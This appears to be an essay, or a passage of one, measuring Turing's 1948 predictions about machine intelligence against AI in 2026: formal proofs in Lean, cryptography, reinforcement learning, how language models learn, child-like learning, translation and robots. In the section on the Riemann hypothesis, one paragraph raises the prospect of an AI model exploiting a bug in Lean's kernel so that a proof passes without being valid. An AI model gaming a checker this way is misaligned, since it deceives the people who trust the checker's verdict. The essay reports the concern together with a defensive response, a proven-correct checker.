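In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had presumably never seen the unpublished report, made an early attempt with a program called the Logic Theorist. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of the same book, Principia Mathematica. The program worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove and used rules of thumb to choose its steps, instead of searching exhaustively, which Newell, Shaw and Simon called the British Museum algorithm. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open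 since the 1930s, after searching for about eight days.

Mathematicians now use a language model to propose a proof in a language such as Lean, and a second program to check every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean's kernel, the small program at its centre that must accept a proof before it counts as correct. Lean has taken over the role that Turing gave to *Principia*, while the model provides the direction that his plan lacked. The model can make mistakes because the checker rejects them. Turing answered the objection from Gödel's theorem by saying that an intelligent machine need not be infallible, and this arrangement fits that answer better than his own plan did.

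The arrangement depends heavily on the checker. Breitner recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in the kernel, and some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. He has not seen an AI try this without being asked to. He still wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and mathematicians needed it within months.

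### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

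The proof took a day to check, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several checkers written in different programming languages, including con-leche, then accepted the proof.

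The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has no version for people to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis written by a human, Alessandro Masullo, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

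This is a major success for Turing's idea of search, but it also shows the idea's limits. A valid proof is a combination with a required property that a machine can test for. Mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true, and nobody has a test for a good explanation that a machine could run. One can call looking for an explanation a search too, but then the word covers almost any kind of thinking and Turing's claim becomes hard to disprove.

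It is also hard to say how much of the initiative was the machine's, since Alpöge guided Claude for months. By contrast, Torres notes, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In September an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, also largely on its own, by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. It needed 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Those results are better evidence of machine initiative than Claude's more famous proof.

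Turing would not have drawn the line sharply. He wrote that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. A man has to absorb other people's techniques for twenty years and may then make a very few discoveries of his own, so Turing saw the search for new techniques as the work of the whole human community and called it the "cultural search". The number theorist Filippo Nuccio has remarked that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

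### A problem full of pictures

Turing did not explain his advice about diagrams, but it comes straight after his remark about the chess machine's eyes, so he presumably wanted to avoid work that required the machine to see. That was sensible in 1948. He put the memory of the Manchester computer at 1,100 binary digits, and a single black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 dots would have taken up 1,024 of them.

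Topology, the study of shapes under stretching and bending, is among the branches of mathematics furthest from what Turing advised. According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners in the matching. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing exotic spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

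There are two proofs. The lead paper uses Khovanov homology, a way of telling knots and links apart, and follows a programme that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, illustrates the central idea, the "lasagna filling", with a drawing of orange surfaces that run between balls and meet them in red loops. The other proof counts solutions, known as monopoles, to certain equations. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that this is the proof Lean has checked, and that it shows at least one exotic sphere exists. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many.

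The argument that people explain with pictures is the one without a Lean proof. This may simply be because little of Khovanov homology has been put into Lean, and not because Turing's advice still holds. Morrison describes the existing work as a "tiny start", and has set up a public project to finish it, to which people can send their AIs. The monopole proof is also in topology. Mathematicians can write down a knot as a list of its crossings, and a machine that works from the list doesn't need to see the knot. By 2026 Turing's advice had become unnecessary because even topology needs little contact with the outside world, which should have pleased him.

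### Cryptography

Turing expected most from cryptography because he thought it closely resembled physics. The cipher system corresponds to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the key for a day or a message to a constant that the physicist has to determine. Unlike physics, ciphers are made of separate symbols, which a digital machine handles very easily. A machine could therefore practise something like scientific discovery without a laboratory.

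He had good reason to think this would work, though he could not put it in the report. During the war he had designed the Bombe, which Copeland and Proudfoot describe as a machine for searching through the wheel positions of the German Enigma. It produced likely settings, which people then tried on an Enigma or a replica. If even a few words of German came out, the setting was right. This is an intellectual search with a quick and reliable test, much like searching for a proof and checking it with Lean. But in Turing's terms the Bombe did only the easier half of a physicist's job, because the codebreakers already knew the laws (how Enigma worked) and used the machine to look for the constants (its settings).

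One weakness of the comparison is that cipher designers respond to progress in codebreaking with new ciphers, while the laws of nature stay the same however much physicists learn. A common modern cipher has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so a machine limited to Turing's 10²⁰ steps could try only a tiny fraction of them. Computers made his kind of codebreaking faster, but they also made it easy to use ciphers that defeat it.

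Attackers therefore look for weaknesses in the mathematics behind the ciphers. The mathematician Peter Shor made the best-known discovery of this kind in 1994, a method that would let a large enough quantum computer quickly find the prime factors of very large numbers. Much of the encryption on the internet came to depend on this being too hard to do.

In August 2024 the American standards agency NIST published cryptographic standards meant to withstand quantum computers, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These two rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. In hundreds of dimensions, finding the grid point nearest to a given spot becomes extremely hard.

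None of this is what Turing described. Shor is a human, and he had no intercepted messages and recovered no keys. He also didn't have to work out an unknown system, because the designers publish these systems in full. His discovery belongs as much to mathematics, Turing's fifth field, as to cryptography, his fourth. On published results alone, mathematics has been the more rewarding of the two for machines.

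But published results are a worse guide to progress in cryptography than in the other fields. An intelligence agency that can read another country's messages has good reason to hide this, because the other country would change its ciphers if it found out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much such agencies have achieved with machines.

Readers who looked for evidence that machines were good at breaking ciphers when Turing's report was first printed in 1968 would have found almost none. The British government kept Colossus, the electronic computer its codebreakers had used from 1944, so secret that few people had heard of it before the 1970s, and the full account came out only in 2000.

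## Did machines have to be taught, and was language out of reach without a body?

Colossus could not learn. Its designers worked out a method, and the machine carried it out faster than people could. Turing thought that intelligence needs initiative as well as the discipline to follow a method, and the 1948 report, in Copeland's edition, gives two routes to a machine with both.

One route, which Turing called the "direct method", was to start with a universal machine and try to "graft some initiative" onto it. Programmers would write programs for every kind of job, even jobs not worth doing by machine, and gradually leave more of the choices to the machine. Eventually its behaviour would follow from a fairly small number of general principles. Once these were general enough, people could stop interfering, and the machine would have "grown up".

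The alternative was to take an unorganised machine and train it in discipline and initiative together. Turing wanted researchers to try both routes. His own experiment covered only half of the training route, because turning a P-type into a universal machine gave it discipline but no initiative.

### The child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave a practical argument for training. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of memory to do well at the imitation game. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need some fifty years to fill that memory, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He suggested instead writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. The phrase "child machine" comes from this paper, though the idea was already in the 1948 report.

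By 1950 Turing had also become less hopeful about teaching through pleasure and pain. In 1948 he wanted to organise a whole machine through those two signals. In 1950 he wrote that they could be only part of the teaching, because if a teacher has no other channel, the amount of information he can pass on is limited to the number of rewards and punishments he gives. He wrote that a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". He proposed using rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, and then teaching it everything else through "unemotional" channels.

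He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas in his own earlier experiment he had to reconstruct the P-type's entire table before he could train it.

For decades most AI researchers followed something like the direct method. In 1984, for example, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project whose staff wrote out common-sense knowledge by hand, eventually in millions of statements. The language models of 2026 were built by training instead. They still run on universal machines, under programs written by people (and increasingly by other models), but nobody wrote the models' knowledge into those programs.

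### How a language model learns

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Developers lay out a network of artificial neurons and give each of its billions of connections a random weight.
2. They cut an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, a probability of coming next.
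3. A program checks which token really came next. It works out, for every weight, whether a small rise or a small fall would have made that token more probable, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.
4. The developers continue in the same way with example conversations, so that the model answers a question instead of merely continuing the text.
5. The model writes several answers to the same question, picking each token partly at random. People, another model or an automatic check (such as running a piece of code) then score the answers. The program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

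The last step is very close to the P-type, which also made random choices and then received pleasure or pain. It can be just as crude. A common version applies one score equally to every token of an answer thousands of tokens long, much as Turing's pain signal erased every tentative entry. But each score changes the weights only a little, so an undeserved reward does little harm, whereas one badly timed pleasure signal made a P-type's mistakes permanent.

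Most of the learning happens before any reward, however, for a reason Turing gave in 1950. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and the model has to write a whole answer to get it. Each token of text can carry up to about 17 bits, because it is one choice out of 100,000. The text therefore serves as Turing's unemotional channel. He would have used rewards to make the machine obey a language and then taught it through that language, whereas developers teach the language first and use rewards afterwards to make the model obey.

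### What reinforcement learning owes to Turing

Andrew Barto and his former student Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning. Barto (2019) opens *Reinforcement Learning* with the rule of Turing's P-type machine, presenting it as one of the earliest ideas about how to achieve AI, but adds that Turing "did little to develop this idea". In its announcement, ACM, the society that gives the award, traced the approach to Turing's 1950 paper rather than the 1948 report.

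Barto and Sutton got the idea from another source, the physiologist Harry Klopf, who thought that each neuron in the brain seeks its own form of pleasure and avoids its own form of pain. Barto joined a project to test this hypothesis in the late 1970s. He told Communications of the ACM that it was "kind of a crazy idea" at a time when people treated neurons as logic gates. Turing had treated them that way in his A-type and B-type networks, and his pleasure and pain signals belonged to a different machine, which was not a network.

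When Barto and Sutton looked for earlier research on learning by trial and error, they found surprisingly little. Many researchers who thought they were studying it were studying error correction, in which the teacher supplies the right answer. A teacher who gives rewards doesn't need to know the right answer, just as a film critic can dislike a film without knowing how to make a better one. Farley and Clark's 1954 network did learn from rewards, but their next paper was about pattern recognition, and most of the field also turned to that subject.

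The P-type also hardly addressed the problem of working out which choice in a long series earned a later reward. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that adjusted its score for each position to agree with the scores of the positions likely to follow. Sutton turned this into a general method, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. Turing was early, but the people who made reinforcement learning work mostly did so without drawing on his work. In 2025 Gams wrote in *2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award* that reinforcement learning had moved from the edge of AI research to its centre, most visibly through the training of language models.

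### Memory and speed

Turing had found it too laborious to teach machines by hand. He also held that memory capacity, "more than anything else", determines how complex a machine's behaviour can be. His table lists 1,100 binary digits for the Manchester machine and 60,000 for the planned ACE. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At eight binary digits each, they take up 8 trillion digits, about 7 billion times the memory of the Manchester machine and 130 million times that of the ACE. This is within the range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ digits that Turing quoted in 1950 for the human brain.

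His principle is correct about what a machine could possibly do, but it is little help in predicting what the machine will do. Kimi K2 needed exactly as much memory before its training, when its weights were random and it could only have produced gibberish. Turing's billion digits for the imitation game also look too few, at least with present methods. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, takes up about that much at eight digits a weight, and it could not keep up a sensible conversation.

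Turing based his limit on a machine's speed on the speed of light. Light travels 3 × 10¹⁰ centimetres a second, so if it has to cross one centimetre between steps, a machine can take at most 3 × 10¹⁰ steps a second. A hundred years is about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the machine could take at most about 10²⁰ steps in that time.

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which is 380,000 times Turing's limit for a hundred years of computing. Its chips tick fewer than 2 billion times a second, more than fifteen times slower than his maximum, but each chip does hundreds of thousands of operations at every tick, and Meta used up to 16,000 chips at once. Turing's limit applies only to steps that have to follow one another. In training, a program can work on all the tokens of a passage together because it already has the whole text, and different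 chips can process different passages.

Turing's own networks also work in parallel, although he had to work through the units one at a time because he was using a pencil. All the units of an A-type network change at the same moment, so a network of a billion units would do a billion operations per step.

### Language from text alone

Turing was wrong in 1948 to think that a machine without a body could not feasibly learn languages. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from text alone and wrote fluent English. Later models also take in pictures and sound, but GPT-3 was already fluent without them.

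Turing had begun to change his mind by 1950. In a paper that year, he wrote that people need not worry too much about a child machine's legs and eyes, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions somehow. Keller could still feel the water that her teacher pumped over her hand while spelling the word, so her case shows only that a person can learn with few senses. At the end of the paper, Turing suggested giving a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teaching it English by pointing at things. He did not know whether this was a better start than chess and wanted people to try both.

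One defence of Turing's earlier view is that language models don't learn as people do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put a child's experience by the age of five at about 50 million words, whereas developers train large models on trillions. Even one trillion is 20,000 times as many. Perhaps a machine without a body can learn a language only from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

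Researchers have tested this since 2023 in a yearly competition, the BabyLM Challenge, where the main limits on training text are 10 million and 100 million words. A common test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model scores a point if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model they reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with nearly 90% for individual people.

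This is impressive, but the models do much worse on some rules that children master. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Small models scored barely above chance on tests of such questions, and training on more text (up to 100 million words) did not help. The comparison also favors the models, which may go through their text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once.

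The 2026 competition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe their entry, which led this track when they submitted it and scored 11 points above the baseline they started from. Part of the gain came from using a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. This weakens the comparison with a child, because the large model had already been trained on far more language than a child ever hears. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the track's best score on the English BLiMP at the time of writing, and reports 85.97% for a French-only model on a similar test in Quebec French.

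An experiment from the 2025 competition comes closer to Turing's child machine. In a new track, a small model could learn from a larger teacher model. The winner wrote endings to stories, and the teacher rewarded it for coherence, readability and creativity. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this kind of teaching was not yet as effective as training on ordinary text, which is what one would expect from Turing's argument about "Casabianca".

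### Would eyes help?

If small models fall short because they have no senses, a child's view of the world should help them. In 2024, as Scientific American reported, researchers trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech from a head camera that a boy named Sam wore at times between the ages of six and 25 months. The model learned to match some nouns to pictures of the right objects.

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The paper opens with Turing's proposal to simulate a child's mind. The researchers trained two common kinds of model on 863 hours of video from young children's cameras, then tested whether the models could match words and sentences to the right pictures. Both did little better than chance, though the same kinds of model did well when trained on captioned photographs. Captions describe what is in the picture, but parents often talk about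 things the child isn't looking at. On a 0-to-1 measure of how much better the words fit their own pictures than random ones, the captions scored 0.92 and the children's recordings 0.01.

This result counts against the idea that a machine only needs eyes and ears, but it doesn't refute Turing. At twelve waking hours a day, 863 hours is only 72 days of a child's life. The model also can't act on what it sees, whereas a child can point, grab a cup and ask again. Turing mentioned locomotion as well as sense organs, and recorded video provides only sensory input. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, likewise attributes children's advantage to how they learn rather than how much information they get. Nobody has yet shown whether having a body explains the difference. Children may also have inborn knowledge of grammar or a better learning method.

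### Do the words mean anything?

Another defence of Turing's view is that a model trained only on text learns to arrange words without learning what they mean. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. The other person then writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can make from some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have nothing useful to say, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

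Language models now answer such questions easily, though they have had vastly more text than the octopus. There is also evidence that a model can learn from text about the things it describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. In the same year, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill made the philosophical argument that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and ideas. For example, people know what "justice" and "electron" mean without having seen either.

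Critics such as the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum can still say that something is missing. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, he complains that systems which beat biologists at protein folding "don't know what a protein is". That is fair for a program that only predicts shapes. But a language model can explain what a protein is and answer follow-up questions, so for such a model the complaint must be about a kind of understanding that doesn't affect its answers. That objection doesn't support Turing's claim that a machine could not feasibly learn language without a body.

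### Translation

Turing thought translation was a more feasible place to start than learning languages. Early attempts followed the direct method. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The organisers hoped for practical systems within about five years. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no immediate prospect of anything useful. American funding largely ended after that.

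Machine translation improved when researchers stopped writing rules and trained systems on texts that people had already translated. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, and first tested it on translation from English into German and French. The best translation systems are now general language models. Machines became very good at translating by learning languages first, the reverse of the order Turing expected.

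The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in all 23 of the 2026 translation directions. A language model writes a translation and then keeps revising it. Other language models compare the resulting versions in pairs and vote for the best.

*North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, gives a sense of how far machine translation has come. The best systems have now mostly "solved" an older WMT test set, which goes from English into 55 languages and dialects. The 2026 set, made up of whole documents, is much harder. Older automatic scoring methods no longer agree well with human judges, so Cohere used strong language models to mark the translations. Small differences between systems are hard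 to trust as a result, because the marking models may miss the same kinds of errors that the translation models make. The method is also weaker for languages with few books and websites, because a model has much less to learn from.

### The body he did not build

Turing rejected the idea of building a mechanical man, though he thought it was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine. Machines with cameras and wheels now roam several American cities, though not the countryside, as driverless taxis carrying paying passengers. He was also right to worry about the danger to ordinary citizens. In 2023 California suspended the permits of the taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

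In late 2026 robots can be very good at jobs that people have chosen and prepared for them, such as moving boxes around a warehouse, but their skill is far less general than a language model's. A model can write sensible instructions for clearing up a kitchen it has never seen, but no robot can be relied on to carry them out in whatever kitchen it is put in. One reason is that there is no record of people's hand movements comparable to the trillions of words they have written. Models also have trouble interpreting scenes from a body's point of view. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which models correctly answered only 24 to 52% of questions about footage from wearable cameras.

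Some roboticists therefore start with the brain and add the body afterwards. To build RT-2 in 2023, Google DeepMind took a model that had learned from text and pictures on the web and trained it to write out a robot arm's movements as if they were words. The robot could then pick out objects that were not in its robot training, because the model had learned about them from the web. Turing's "sure" way would have started with the body and let the machine find things out for itself. Turing noted that even this machine would have no contact with "food, sex, sport" and much else that people care about.
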